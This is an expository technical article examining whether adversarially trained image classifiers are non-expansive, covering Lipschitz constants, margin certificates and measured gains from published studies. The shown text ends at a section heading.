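# Can the Non-Expansiveness Observed in Adversarially Robust Neural Networks Be Formally Proved?

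## What non-expansiveness means and what would count as a proof

A function is non-expansive if its outputs for any two inputs are never further apart than the inputs themselves. If two photographs differ by a barely visible amount of noise, such a function's outputs for them differ by no more than that amount. Ordinary neural networks lack this property, and noise that no human would notice can change their output completely. Adversarial training, which includes deliberately harmful noise in the training data, makes networks react much less, and measurements suggest that it makes them non-expansive or close to it. A proof would have to cover every input in some region, not just the inputs that were measured. It would first require choosing the region, how to measure distance, and the scale on which to read the outputs.

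### Classifiers and adversarial training

An image classifier takes a list of $d$ pixel values and assigns the image to one of $K$ classes. A neural network does this in layers, each of which multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a constant vector and applies a nonlinear function to every entry. This function is most often the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The last layer produces $K$ scores, called logits, and the class with the highest logit is the prediction. The margin is the highest logit minus the second highest. During training, the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, and a loss function penalises a low probability for the correct class.

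Strictly speaking, no useful classifier can be non-expansive. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) points out that a classifier's output is a class, which jumps when the input crosses a decision boundary. Non-expansiveness therefore has to be a property of the score function $F$, which maps an input to its vector of logits.

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly so that the network misclassifies it. Petersen and Zech (2025), in *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, define it by three conditions: the altered input $x'$ lies within a set distance of the original $x$, a human would put both in the same class, and the network classifies $x$ correctly but $x'$ wrongly. When Szegedy and colleagues coined the term, they also linked it to expansion by treating the network as a chain of operators and bounding how much each could enlarge a perturbation. According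 to Brau and colleagues, those bounds were particularly large.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave adversarial training its standard form as a min-max problem:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} \ell(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

Here $\theta$ denotes the network's weights, $y$ the correct class and $\ell$ the loss. The perturbation ball is the set of inputs within distance $\varepsilon$ of $x$. The inner maximisation searches the ball for the input with the highest loss, and the outer minimisation adjusts the weights to make that loss small.

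In practice, an attack algorithm called projected gradient descent does the inner search. It starts at some point in the ball, computes the direction in which the loss rises, takes a small step that way, moves back into the ball if it has left, and repeats. The training procedure then updates the weights using the perturbed input instead of the original. Mądry and colleagues ran the search from 100,000 random starting points around each of five examples and found that the final losses clustered tightly, without outliers. They conceded that isolated points with a much higher loss might still exist. The search therefore gives a lower bound on the worst loss, and adversarial training minimises that bound.

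The same gap affects how researchers report results. Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that a network classifies correctly and keeps in the same class under every perturbation up to a set size. Measuring it with an attack gives only an upper bound, because a better attack might succeed where this one failed. The 89% that Mądry and colleagues reported for handwritten digits and the 46% for small colour photographs are upper bounds of this kind. Certified robust accuracy counts only the correctly classified test inputs for which there is a proof of robustness, so it is a lower bound.

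### Gain, Lipschitz constant and Jacobian

For two different inputs $x$ and $x'$, the gain is the size of the output change divided by the size of the input change:

$$\frac{\|F(x)-F(x')\|}{\|x-x'\|}$$

The Lipschitz constant $L$ is the largest gain over all pairs of inputs (strictly, the supremum, since there may be no pair that attains it). It is global if the pairs range over the whole input space and local if they come from a smaller region. A network is non-expansive on a region when its Lipschitz constant there is at most one. Much of the literature calls such a network 1-Lipschitz, but "non-expansive" is also used for classifiers, as in *L2-Nonexpansive Neural Networks* (2018).

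Whether a network is non-expansive depends on the norms used to measure changes in its input and output. The Euclidean norm is the usual length of a vector, while the maximum norm, which Mądry and colleagues used for their perturbations, records only the largest change to any single pixel value. Mixing the two can make even the map that returns its input unchanged look expansive. If all 3,072 numbers in a 32-by-32 colour image shift by the same small amount, the output change in the Euclidean norm is $\sqrt{3072}$, or about 55, times the input change in the maximum norm. Norms are Euclidean from here on unless stated otherwise.

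The largest gain of a linear map is the spectral norm of its matrix $W$, which equals the largest singular value of $W$. A rotation has gain one in every direction. A projection that discards some coordinates also has spectral norm one, but its gain is zero in the discarded directions, so it is non-expansive without preserving distances. The ReLU has a Lipschitz constant of one. The Lipschitz constant of a composition of functions is at most the product of their constants, so multiplying the constants of all layers gives an upper bound on the network's gain, called the layer-product bound. It is the simplest certified upper bound, meaning a number that provably limits the gain throughout the stated region. A gain found by sampling or by an attack is a lower bound on the true maximum.

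A nonlinear network has no single matrix, but at almost every input it has a Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the inputs. The spectral norm of the Jacobian $J(x)$ is the largest gain for very small steps away from $x$. To get from there to all pairs, take two inputs and follow the straight segment between them, adding up the small output changes:

$$\|F(x')-F(x)\| = \Big\|\int_0^1 J\big(x+t(x'-x)\big)(x'-x)\,dt\Big\| \le \max_t \big\|J\big(x+t(x'-x)\big)\big\|\cdot\|x'-x\|$$

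If the Jacobian norm is at most one along the whole segment between two inputs, the gain between them is also at most one. Conversely, a non-expansive network cannot have a Jacobian norm above one anywhere in the interior of the region, because two inputs close enough together along the direction the Jacobian stretches most would then have a gain above one.

The argument requires the segment between any two points in the region to stay inside it, so the region must be convex. Take a flat ring with inner radius 1, cut out a wedge of 0.1 radians, and let the function return each point's angle. Its slope is never above one, but two points on either side of the cut at the inner edge are 0.1 apart and their values differ by about 6.2, so the gain is about 62. Jordan and Dimakis (2020), in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks*, state that the Lipschitz constant equals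 the largest Jacobian norm for any open region, and the ring is a counterexample. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, include the convexity condition. The error doesn't affect the cases of interest, because perturbation balls and the set of all images with pixel values between 0 and 1 are convex.

ReLU networks have no Jacobian at some inputs. They divide the input space into regions, and within each one the same ReLU units are active and the network is linear. The derivative can jump at the borders between regions, but these have zero volume, and *LipBaB* (2021) notes that they can be ignored when computing the Lipschitz constant. This works because a line segment between two inputs crosses finitely many regions and the network is continuous at the borders, so the changes along the pieces add up to the total change. More generally, any Lipschitz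 function is differentiable almost everywhere by Rademacher's theorem, which *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* (2018) uses to equate the function's Lipschitz constant with the supremum of its Jacobian norms. Without the Lipschitz condition, bounding the derivative almost everywhere would not be enough, because a step function has slope zero everywhere except at the step and still changes value.

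Software can still compute the wrong slope at a border. Jordan and Dimakis write the identity function, which has slope 1 everywhere, as $2x - \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$. PyTorch sets the derivative of the ReLU at zero to zero, so it returns a slope of 2 at $x=0$. This incorrect slope is not evidence of expansion. Jordan and Dimakis also prove that almost every choice of weights gives a network without this defect.

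### Small output changes and small gains

The function $f(x) = 0.01\sin(1000x)$ takes values between −0.01 and 0.01, so no two outputs differ by more than 0.02. The gain is therefore at most one for any two inputs at least 0.02 apart. But the derivative, $10\cos(1000x)$, reaches 10, and the gain between $x=0$ and $x=0.001$ is about 8.4.

A test can easily miss this. If pairs of inputs are drawn at random from the interval between 0 and 1, about 96% of them are at least 0.02 apart and cannot show any expansion. An attack on a perturbation ball of radius 0.1 also misses the expansion if it only maximizes the change in the output. That change is at most 0.02, which suggests a gain of 0.2, although the function has slopes fifty times that.

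This matters because the adversarial training objective has no term for slope. It penalises high loss at points in the ball, and a rapid oscillation of tiny amplitude in the score adds almost nothing to that loss. Non-expansiveness limits the amplitude in a ball of radius $\varepsilon$ to $\varepsilon$, but it does not limit the gain between nearby points. The formula alone does not exclude such oscillations, so whether trained networks contain them is an empirical question.

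### Why the scale of the outputs matters

Almost any network can be made non-expansive by rescaling its logits. If a network $g$ has Lipschitz constant $L$, then $f = g/L$ has a Lipschitz constant of one. Dividing every logit by the same positive number does not change which is highest, so $f$ makes the same prediction as $g$ on every input. It therefore has the same decision boundary, accuracy and vulnerability to attack. Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2022), in *Pay attention to your loss*, use this argument to show that 1-Lipschitz networks are no weaker as classifiers than unconstrained ones. If $L$ is unknown, dividing by any certified upper bound on it also makes the network non-expansive.

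Suppose a network with $L = 500$ gives its top two classes logits of 12 and 7. Dividing by $L$ reduces the logits to 0.024 and 0.014, and the margin from 5 to 0.01. The predicted class stays the same, but if these are the only two classes, its softmax probability falls from 99.3% to 50.25%.

Any network with a finite Lipschitz constant, robust or not, can be made non-expansive by dividing its outputs by that constant, so showing that a classifier can be made non-expansive reveals nothing about adversarial training. The claim becomes informative if we fix the output scale, for example by using the trained logits without rescaling, or if we compare the gain with the margin, since dividing the outputs by a constant shrinks both by the same factor.

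Once the scale of the logits is fixed, the loss function matters. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, favors large margins, and multiplying all logits by a positive constant (the inverse temperature) changes the loss without changing any prediction. Béthune and colleagues prove that if training drives this loss to zero on data with at least two different labels, the network's Lipschitz constant must grow without limit. This is because two training inputs with different labels stay a fixed distance apart, while a vanishing loss forces their scores ever further apart. The same growth would occur if an adversarial loss went to zero, since the allowed perturbations include zero and the adversarial loss is therefore never lower than the ordinary loss. Non-expansiveness on the raw logits therefore depends partly on when training stops.

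The input scale has a similar effect. Storing pixels as numbers from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1, and adjusting the first layer to match, divides every gain by 255. Non-expansiveness also depends on whether the output means logits or probabilities. Luo and colleagues show that the softmax has a Lipschitz constant of one half, so a network whose logits have gains of up to two still has non-expansive probabilities.

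### The margin certificate

Comparing gain with margin yields a guarantee about predictions. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, proved that if $F$ has Lipschitz constant at most $L$ in the Euclidean norm and margin $M$ at the input $x$, then no perturbation smaller than

$$\frac{M}{\sqrt{2}\,L}$$

can change the predicted class.

The derivation takes a few lines. Let $c$ be the predicted class and $j$ any other, and let a perturbation $\delta$ change their logits by $a$ and $b$. The lead of $c$ over $j$ was at least $M$, and it falls by at most $|a|+|b|$. These two changes are entries of the full output change, whose length is at most $L\|\delta\|$, so $a^2+b^2 \le L^2\|\delta\|^2$. For a fixed sum of squares, $|a|+|b|$ is largest when the two are equal, which gives

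$$|a|+|b| \le \sqrt{2}\,\sqrt{a^2+b^2} \le \sqrt{2}\,L\,\|\delta\|.$$

Class $c$ stays ahead of every other class as long as $\sqrt{2}L\|\delta\|$ is smaller than $M$. In the worst case, the top logit falls and another rises by the same amount. The factor $\sqrt{2}$ changes with the norm. Luo and colleagues give it as $2^{1-1/p}$ for the $p$-norm, which makes it 2 for the maximum norm. For a two-class network with a single score $s$ whose sign decides the class, the radius is $|s|/L$, with no extra factor.

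The earlier example has a certified radius of $5/(\sqrt{2}\cdot 500)$, or about 0.007, and the rescaled network has the same radius. The gain alone is uninformative because rescaling changes it without changing the radius, which depends on the ratio of margin to gain. A non-expansive network with tiny margins therefore has tiny certificates. The certificate also guarantees only that the prediction is stable, so a network that is wrong at $x$ stays wrong throughout the ball.

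The formula works only with an upper bound in place of $L$. An estimate below $L$ would make the radius too large, and the guarantee could then be false. An upper bound, however, can make the radius much too small. For a small image classifier with ordinary training, Tsuzuku and colleagues could certify a median radius of only 0.012, while an attack found adversarial perturbations with a median size of 0.97. The true median size of the smallest adversarial perturbation may lie anywhere between these two values, which differ by a factor of 80.

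A local constant can work as well as a global one if the certified radius stays within the region where the constant applies. Petersen and Zech prove a two-class version that uses only the gains between the central input $x$ and the other points of the ball. Non-expansiveness on the ball, however, concerns every pair of points in it, including pairs where neither point is the centre. Proving that a prediction is robust therefore does not prove that the network is non-expansive on the ball, and the sine function shows how much the two properties can differ.

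### Four claims of rising strength

"Robust networks are non-expansive" can mean at least four things, once the norms and the output scale are fixed:

1. The gain is at most one for every pair in a finite sample.
2. The gain is at most one for every pair inside the perturbation ball around each of a finite set of inputs, such as a test set.
3. The gain is at most one for every pair in the whole input domain.
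4. Every network that a given training method produces has this property over the whole domain.

Each claim implies the ones before it, provided the sampled pairs lie inside the balls. The bound of 1 is a convention, and a reader can replace it with 1.1 throughout to mean "nearly non-expansive".

Computing the gains of the sampled pairs is enough to prove the claim about those pairs, or to refute it if any gain is above one. Measurement cannot prove more than this, even if it uses Jacobian norms instead of gains. *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks* (2023) uses the largest Jacobian norm in a finite sample as a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant, and warns that the average norm is not enough to support claims about the constant. Statistical methods such as CLEVER extrapolate from sampled gradients to the likely maximum, but Luo and colleagues note that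 the result is not a formal certificate.

Sampling can badly underestimate the Lipschitz constant, as networks with random weights show. *Optimal estimates for the $\ell^p$-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks* (Dirksen, Finke and colleagues, 2025) studies very wide networks with one output and no constant terms, with random weights scaled so that each hidden layer preserves the length of its input on average. The gain between any fixed input and the all-zero input is typically around one, but the Lipschitz constant is of the order of $\sqrt{d}$, with a factor that grows very slowly with depth. For the small colour images above, $\sqrt{d}$ is about 55. Directions with a high gain exist at every scale, but a randomly chosen direction is almost never close to one.

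Proving the claim about balls requires a certified upper bound of at most one on the network's Lipschitz constant on each ball. Since a ball is convex, it is enough to bound the Jacobian norm by one almost everywhere in it. For a ReLU network this is in principle a finite check, with one matrix for each linear region that the ball overlaps, but the number of regions makes it very hard in practice. The claim is false if any ball contains two points whose outputs are farther apart than the points themselves. Such a pair exists whenever an overlapping linear region has a matrix with spectral norm above one, because the matrix increases the distance between two points in the overlap by exactly that factor if they are separated along the direction it stretches most.

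An upper bound above one on a network's gain does not show whether the network is expansive. Suppose a network has two layers and no ReLU. The first layer doubles one coordinate and halves another, and the second does the reverse. The product of the layer bounds is 4, but the network returns its input unchanged, so its gain is one. When a method reports a bound of 4 for a trained network, the network may be expansive or the method may be loose. Only a lower bound above one would show that the network is expansive.

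The claim about the whole domain covers every possible image, including the pixel noise that makes up nearly all of them. A proof for the balls around ten thousand test images does not cover the space between the balls. A global certified bound would, and the most direct one comes from a network in which every layer has a Lipschitz constant of at most one. The whole-domain claim is far easier to refute than the claim about the balls, because any pair of images that the network moves farther apart is a counterexample, even two patterns of static. Such a pair disproves the claim, although it may be poor evidence of how the network behaves on photographs. Whether the claim can hold also depends on the domain. Luo and colleagues report that the standard attention layer of transformers, the networks behind large language models, has no finite Lipschitz constant over all inputs, so for these networks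 the claim can only hold on a bounded domain.

The claim about a training method also covers networks that nobody has trained yet, so checking finished networks one at a time can never prove it. A proof must use what the method does to bound the gain for every dataset, architecture and random starting point within its assumptions. This is easy when the method forces each layer to be non-expansive. Adversarial training imposes no such constraint, so a proof would have to show that the min-max objective, or the path that training takes in lowering it, keeps the gain down. A single expansive network that the method has actually produced is enough to refute the claim. An expansive network built by hand with a very low adversarial loss refutes only the narrower claim that a low adversarial loss implies non-expansiveness, because training might never produce such a network. An isolated counterexample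 would not refute the weaker claim that the method produces a non-expansive network with high probability. Refuting that would require showing that expansive networks occur more often than the claim allows.

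## Measurements on adversarially trained networks

Researchers have found that adversarially trained networks have much lower gains near test images than ordinary networks do, across several datasets, architectures and measurement methods. But non-expansiveness requires a gain of at most one, and the published gains for adversarially trained networks are above one in the norms the researchers chose. Some are high enough to rule out non-expansiveness in other norms too.

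### How a search estimates the gain

Researchers usually estimate the gain around an image by adapting projected gradient descent, the attack used in adversarial training. They search the perturbation ball for the point with the highest gain relative to the image at the centre, rather than the point with the highest loss. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian et al., 2020) uses ten steps, each a fifth of the ball's radius.

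The result is the gain between two actual inputs, so a value above one refutes non-expansiveness on that ball, and anyone can confirm it by running the network on both inputs. A value below one does not prove non-expansiveness, because the search can stop at a local maximum or step over a narrow feature and miss pairs with a larger gain. On the function $0.01\sin(1000x)$, with a ball of radius 0.1, each step would be 0.02 long and would skip more than three periods of the sine. More steps and starting points can raise the estimate but do not make it an upper bound.

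Yang and colleagues run one search per test image and report the mean of the results, which lowers the figure further. A mean above one proves that at least one image has a gain above one nearby, but a mean below one does not rule out such images. If 99 images had a gain of 0.5 and one had a gain of 20, the mean would be about 0.7.

Random sampling is weaker still, because random directions rarely come close to the ones a network stretches most. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) reports the average gain over pairs that differ by Gaussian noise, so it claims no certified radius. Bai, Anderson and colleagues (2023) combine an accurate network with a robust one in *Improving the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off of Classifiers via Adaptive Smoothing*. They can certify the combination if the robust network has a certified Lipschitz constant, but they use an estimate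 if it has only withstood attacks.

### Gains around test images

Yang and colleagues compared training methods on handwritten digits (MNIST), house numbers (SVHN), small colour photographs (CIFAR-10) and larger photographs from a subset of ImageNet classes (Restricted ImageNet). One method, TRADES, is a variant of adversarial training that penalises differences between the network's outputs on original and perturbed images. A parameter $\beta$ sets the penalty's weight. The table lists the mean estimated gains on test images.

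| Data | Ball radius | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | TRADES, $\beta=6$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, smaller network | 0.1 | 67.25 | 8.84 | 2.87 |
| MNIST, larger network | 0.1 | 23.06 | 6.09 | 1.36 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 149.82 | 16.51 | 5.20 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 425.71 | 26.23 | 13.05 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 32,228.51 | 287.97 | 200.90 |

Adversarial training lowered the estimate by a factor of 16 on CIFAR-10 and 112 on Restricted ImageNet. No value in the table is below one, and the lowest mean in the study is 1.36.

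The values above one that Yang and colleagues report are weak evidence of expansion in the ordinary sense, because they use different norms for the input and output changes. They divide the sum of the absolute changes in all class scores by the largest change to any single pixel value. By that measure, even the map that returns a CIFAR-10 image unchanged has a gain of 3,072.

The same figures do rule out non-expansiveness for three of the networks when the maximum norm is applied to both inputs and outputs. With ten classes, the largest change in any score is at least a tenth of the sum of the changes, so dividing the figures by ten gives a valid lower bound. This bound is 2.6 for the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, 1.7 for the one trained on SVHN and 1.3 for the CIFAR-10 network trained with TRADES. All three therefore increase the distance between some pair of inputs inside a perturbation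 ball, measured in the norm that defined the perturbations during training. For the robust MNIST networks, the bound is below one, so it doesn't show whether they are non-expansive.

Converting to the Euclidean norm costs more. For $K$ classes and $d$ pixel values, the Euclidean length of the output change is at least its sum of absolute entries divided by $\sqrt{K}$, and the Euclidean length of the input change is at most $\sqrt{d}$ times its largest entry. If $G$ is a gain in the norms of the table, the Euclidean gain between the same two inputs is therefore at least

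$$\frac{G}{\sqrt{Kd}}.$$

For CIFAR-10 the divisor is $\sqrt{10\cdot 3072}$, or about 175. The ordinary network must have a Euclidean gain of at least 2.4 somewhere, so it is expansive. For the adversarially trained network the lower bound is 0.15. That network could be non-expansive, but it could also have a gain far above one, since the search did not maximize the Euclidean gain.

One robustly trained network in the study, trained with TRADES ($\beta=1$) on Restricted ImageNet, fails even this lenient test, with a mean of 2,144.66. For nine classes and images of 224 by 224 pixels, the divisor is about 1,160, and it would be lower for smaller images. The network therefore has a Euclidean gain of at least 1.8 on some pair of inputs, although it classified 79.9% of the test images correctly under attack.

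Li and Yu (2022) give further counterexamples in *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization*. They trained an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 with adversarial training that computes each perturbation in a single step, and added a penalty that keeps the loss nearly linear around each training image. Using the same formula as Yang and colleagues, they found mean gains between 260 and 294, depending on the weight of the penalty. Dividing by 175 gives Euclidean gains of at least 1.5 for all five networks. If they measured probabilities, the logits would have gains at least twice as high, because the softmax has a Lipschitz constant of one half in every $p$-norm, as proved in *Softmax is $1/2$-Lipschitz* (2025). The networks still classified 46% to 52% of the test images correctly under a strong attack.

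Li and Yu call these figures upper bounds, but they come from a search that maximises the gain, so they are lower estimates of the true maximum. That maximum may be much higher, because a similar search for the minimum missed by a wide margin. Minimising the gain gave means of 20 to 23, but the true minimum is zero. A network with 3,072 inputs and ten outputs has a Jacobian that maps at least 3,062 independent directions to zero, and at almost every input, a small enough step along one of them leaves a ReLU network's output unchanged.

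Li and Yu's networks withstood attacks on CIFAR-10 at least as well as the adversarially trained network that Yang and colleagues measured, yet their estimated gains are ten times as high. Differences in architecture, search settings and the scale of the class scores could all contribute, so the absolute numbers are hard to compare across papers, and comparisons within one study are safer.

### Gain, margin and output scale

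Even within a study, gain does not fully determine robustness. On CIFAR-10, Yang and colleagues also tested gradient regularisation, which penalises steep changes in the loss around training images. Its mean gain of 28.5 was close to the 26.2 of adversarial training, but its accuracy under attack was only 21%, compared with 44% for adversarial training. TRADES with $\beta=1$ had a gain of 28.0 and also reached 44%. Adding dropout, which switches off random units during training, lowered the gain of both TRADES networks on CIFAR-10. It raised the gain of the adversarially trained network from 26.2 to 31.6 but left that network's accuracy under attack nearly unchanged.

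The margin certificate gives reason to expect this, because a network with larger margins can have a higher gain and still be robust. Yang and colleagues prove a version of that result in which a prediction holds throughout a ball of radius $r$ if the predicted class leads by 2 and no class score has a local gain above $1/r$. At the radius of 0.031 used for CIFAR-10, each score may then have a gain of up to 32. Robustness at such radii does not require the raw scores to be non-expansive, and nothing in adversarial training favours a gain of one over a gain of, say, five.

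Part of the measured reduction may also come from the scale of the logits. In tests of classifiers on a public robustness leaderboard, most of the CIFAR-10 networks trained against maximum-norm perturbations were underconfident, and their probabilities matched their actual accuracy best after the logits were multiplied by a factor above one. Some of the robust networks' advantage in a comparison of raw gains therefore comes from their small logits, and the tables do not include the margins needed to calculate how much.

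Measuring how the difference between two class scores changes is more relevant to robustness. The CLEVER method, which *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) reviews, samples gradients of the predicted class's score minus a rival's score at points near the input. The estimated Lipschitz constant can then be compared directly with the predicted class's lead over the rival, which an attacker must overcome.

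### Jacobians and local linearity

A search that evaluates a network at only a few points per image cannot detect oscillations between those points. Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization*, tested this more directly by computing Jacobians. They trained a seven-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10, once normally and once on adversarial perturbations of Euclidean size up to 1.75, the smallest size at which an attack fooled the normally trained network on almost every image. The normally trained network classified 93.5% of unperturbed test images correctly, and the adversarially trained one classified 83.6% correctly.

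Roth and colleagues extracted the Jacobian at 200 random test images and at an adversarially perturbed copy of each. They fixed the set of active ReLU units, ran randomly perturbed copies of the image through the resulting linear network, and recovered the Jacobian by linear regression. They then computed all its singular values, which are the gains along a set of mutually perpendicular directions. The singular values were markedly smaller after adversarial training.

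These results show that adversarial training produces a lower gain than ordinary training, but not whether that gain is below one. Roth and colleagues plot the singular values as curves for the map from the image to the last hidden layer. One more matrix maps that layer to the logits, and it may enlarge or shrink distances. They also standardise each image to zero mean and unit variance before it enters the network, which rescales any gain measured on the standardised image.

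In both robust and ordinary networks, adversarial perturbations pointed strongly along the directions with the largest singular values, so attacks tend to find the directions that a network stretches most. Gradient searches can work well where a network is nearly linear because each step then resembles a step of the power method, a standard way to compute a matrix's largest singular value by repeated multiplication. Roth and colleagues prove that this resemblance becomes an equivalence under strict conditions.

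To find out how far the linear approximation holds, they moved away from each image by a vector $z$ and measured

$$\big\|\phi(x+z)-\big(\phi(x)+J_\phi(x)\,z\big)\big\|,$$

where $\phi$ is the output of the last hidden layer. This is the distance between the network's actual response and the response that its Jacobian at $x$ predicts. They chose $z$ both at random and with an attack, since an attack is likely to find directions in which the approximation is poor. For the adversarially trained network, the deviation stayed small up to about the perturbation size used in training. The ordinary network departed from linearity much sooner.

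A network with a small deviation could still have a steep ripple of tiny amplitude. Roth and colleagues also computed the largest singular value of the Jacobian at the displaced points $x+z$, where such a ripple could show up as a large slope. Near the images, this value stayed low for the adversarially trained network but grew large for the ordinary one. This is the best available evidence against rapid oscillations like those of the sine function. The measurements cover only random and adversarial directions from 200 images, and a perturbation ball in 3,072 dimensions has a great many other directions.

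Not every kind of adversarial training preserves this near-linearity. Li and Yu describe how training with a single-step attack can collapse. Within one epoch, accuracy against a multi-step attack drops to zero, while accuracy against the single-step attack keeps rising. One collapsed network classified 78.4% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly under the single-step attack and none under the multi-step attack. The loss function's departure from linearity jumped at the same time as the collapse. A claim about what adversarial training does to gain must therefore specify the attack that generates the training examples. Networks are still often close enough to linear near an image that Johnson and Rim (2026), in *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions*, compute small adversarial perturbations from a linear approximation of the network, without a gradient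 search.

### Near the data and away from it

The linear regions of a ReLU network also show where training has an effect. Roth and colleagues added random noise to an input and counted the units that were active both before and after. If most active units stay the same over a given distance, the linear regions there are large. Adversarial training increased this overlap considerably around test images but had no effect on it around inputs drawn uniformly at random from the input domain, which look like static.

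A network may cross many borders between regions while its slope hardly changes, so region size does not measure gain. Still, the result gives no reason to expect that the low gain near photographs extends to the rest of the input domain. *L2-Nonexpansive Neural Networks* similarly describes the mainstream approach as fortifying a network around its training points, in contrast to methods that bound its response everywhere. These measurements offer no support for the claim that robust networks are non-expansive on the whole domain.

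Roth and colleagues also trained a network on ordinary images with a penalty on the largest singular value of its Jacobian at each image, which lowered the gain near the data. They chose the strength of the penalty so that accuracy on unperturbed images (84.6%) nearly matched that of the adversarially trained network. The two networks were equally robust, which suggests that lower local gain helps make adversarially trained networks robust. A third network, trained with a penalty on the spectral norms of the individual weight matrices, had almost the same singular values as the ordinary network and was not much more robust.

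### Why the layers can stay large

In *Large Norms of CNN Layers Do Not Hurt Adversarial Robustness*, Liang and Huang (2020) trained four convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 (VGG-11, ResNet-18, SENet-18 and RegNetX-200MF), each with ordinary training and with three forms of adversarial training. For every layer they computed the largest gain in the maximum norm, which for a matrix is the largest sum of absolute entries in any row. The gains in the robust networks were similar to those in the ordinary networks or larger, and they were especially large in the ResNet and the SENet. This makes the failure of the layer penalty less surprising.

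These figures are for single layers, so they do not show whether the whole networks have gains above one. But they mean that the layer-product bound is unlikely to reveal a robust network's lower gain, at least in the maximum norm. The comparison could in principle give a different result in the Euclidean norm, because a layer's spectral norm can differ from its maximum-norm gain by a factor of up to the square root of one of the matrix's dimensions.

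Liang and Huang also tried several penalties on layer norms without adversarial training, but none of the networks kept any meaningful accuracy under perturbations of 4/255 or 8/255. At 1/255, the strongest penalty on the maximum-norm gains cut the ResNet's accuracy under attack from 37.0% to 20.0% and lowered the accuracy of the other three networks. Some milder restrictions raised accuracy. For example, the ResNet reached 43.2% when the singular values of its layers were clipped at 1.5.

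A network can be insensitive although its layers are not, because the layer-product bound assumes that each layer receives its input along the direction it stretches most. Suppose the first layer stretches one direction tenfold and outputs the result along the unit vector $u$, and the second layer stretches only the direction of the unit vector $v$, also tenfold. Both layers send all perpendicular directions to zero. If $D$ is the diagonal matrix that keeps the active ReLU units and removes the others, the gain of the two layers together is

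$$10\cdot 10\cdot |v^\top D u|.$$

The layer-product bound is 100, but the gain reaches 100 only if $Du$ and $v$ are perfectly aligned. If $v^\top D u$ is 0.005, the gain is 0.5. Two random directions in 512 dimensions typically have an inner product of about 0.04, which would give a gain of about 4. Real layers stretch many directions by different amounts, but the same misalignment can occur between them. The training loss depends on the combined effect of the layers, so adversarial training can lower it by changing how the layers align, without reducing any layer's norm.

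The ReLU can also block a signal altogether. If one layer produces only non-negative numbers and the next multiplies them by −1,000, the results are all zero or negative, and the ReLU turns them into zero. Liang and Huang use this effect to prove that a ReLU network can have arbitrarily large norms in all its layers and still have a Lipschitz constant of zero. They also prove a theorem on robust networks with large Lipschitz constants.

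In many convolutional networks, the norm of a convolution can grow without changing what the network computes. Batch normalisation, which the standard ResNet-18 uses after each convolution, divides the convolution's output by its standard deviation on the training data. If all the convolution's weights double, the standard deviation also doubles, and the normalised output stays the same.

The leaderboard maintainers measured the layers jointly, and their results fit this explanation. They estimated the gain from the image to successive layers in networks with the same 28-layer architecture (WRN-28-10), all trained on CIFAR-10. For each of 256 images, they ran a 50-step search within a ball of radius 8/255, using the same norms as Yang and colleagues. The maintainers let both points of the pair move within the ball, whereas Yang and colleagues had kept one at the centre. This change brings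 the measurement closer to the definition of non-expansiveness.

The ordinary network had the highest gain at every depth. The two most robust networks had the lowest gains at the output, but in the middle layers their gains were second only to the ordinary network's. The maintainers suspected that the activation function caused this, since both networks use Swish, a smooth alternative to the ReLU. When they rescaled each layer's output to unit length, so that only changes of direction counted, all the robust networks had gains of the same order of magnitude at each layer. Across a larger set of architectures, networks with higher accuracy under attack tended to have lower gains. These results, which the maintainers published as plots, establish that the gain is lower than in ordinary training, but not that it is below one.

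The layers of a single network can also respond very differently to different perturbations. *A Few Large Shifts* (Yun, Masukawa and colleagues, 2025) tracked how the difference between an image and an altered copy grows from layer to layer in supervised image classifiers, on 12 combinations of dataset and model. Growth exceeded a preset limit for about 4% of harmless alterations and 88% of adversarial ones. On average, a single transition between layers accounted for 70% of the total growth that an attack produced. Each observed growth factor is a lower bound on that layer's maximum, so the layers could strongly amplify some changes, though harmless ones rarely triggered this. A network can thus become more robust if small perturbations of the image no longer reach the directions that its layers strongly amplify.

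### Reports of outright non-expansiveness

These studies provide evidence that adversarial training reduces a network's gain near the data, often by a factor of ten or more, but none reports that it produced a non-expansive network.

Work from 2025 and 2026 also measures networks made smoother by other means. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) compares an ordinary network with one trained under a penalty on its Jacobian, using certified upper bounds instead of a search. At every tested radius from 1/2 down to 1/256, the penalised network had the smaller average bound and failed less often under attack. A smaller upper bound is a stronger guarantee, but the penalised network's true gain could in principle still be larger than the ordinary network's.

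*Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* uses a loss that penalises pairs of neighbouring inputs whose gain exceeds a chosen limit. For every limit up to 0.224, the loss stayed above zero, so some of the sampled pairs still exceeded the limit. A stronger penalty made violations rarer. Even training that targets the gain directly can therefore fail to enforce the chosen limit, and adversarial training does not target the gain.

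The networks that researchers describe as non-expansive have that property by construction. *Designing Stable Neural Networks using Convex Analysis and ODEs* (2023) presents one such network, NonExpNet, which reached 84.2% accuracy on unperturbed CIFAR-10 images, compared with 90.1% for an adversarially trained residual network. The paper also compared the two networks' robustness, which did not require the adversarially trained one to be non-expansive.

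## Mathematical results on what adversarial training does to a network

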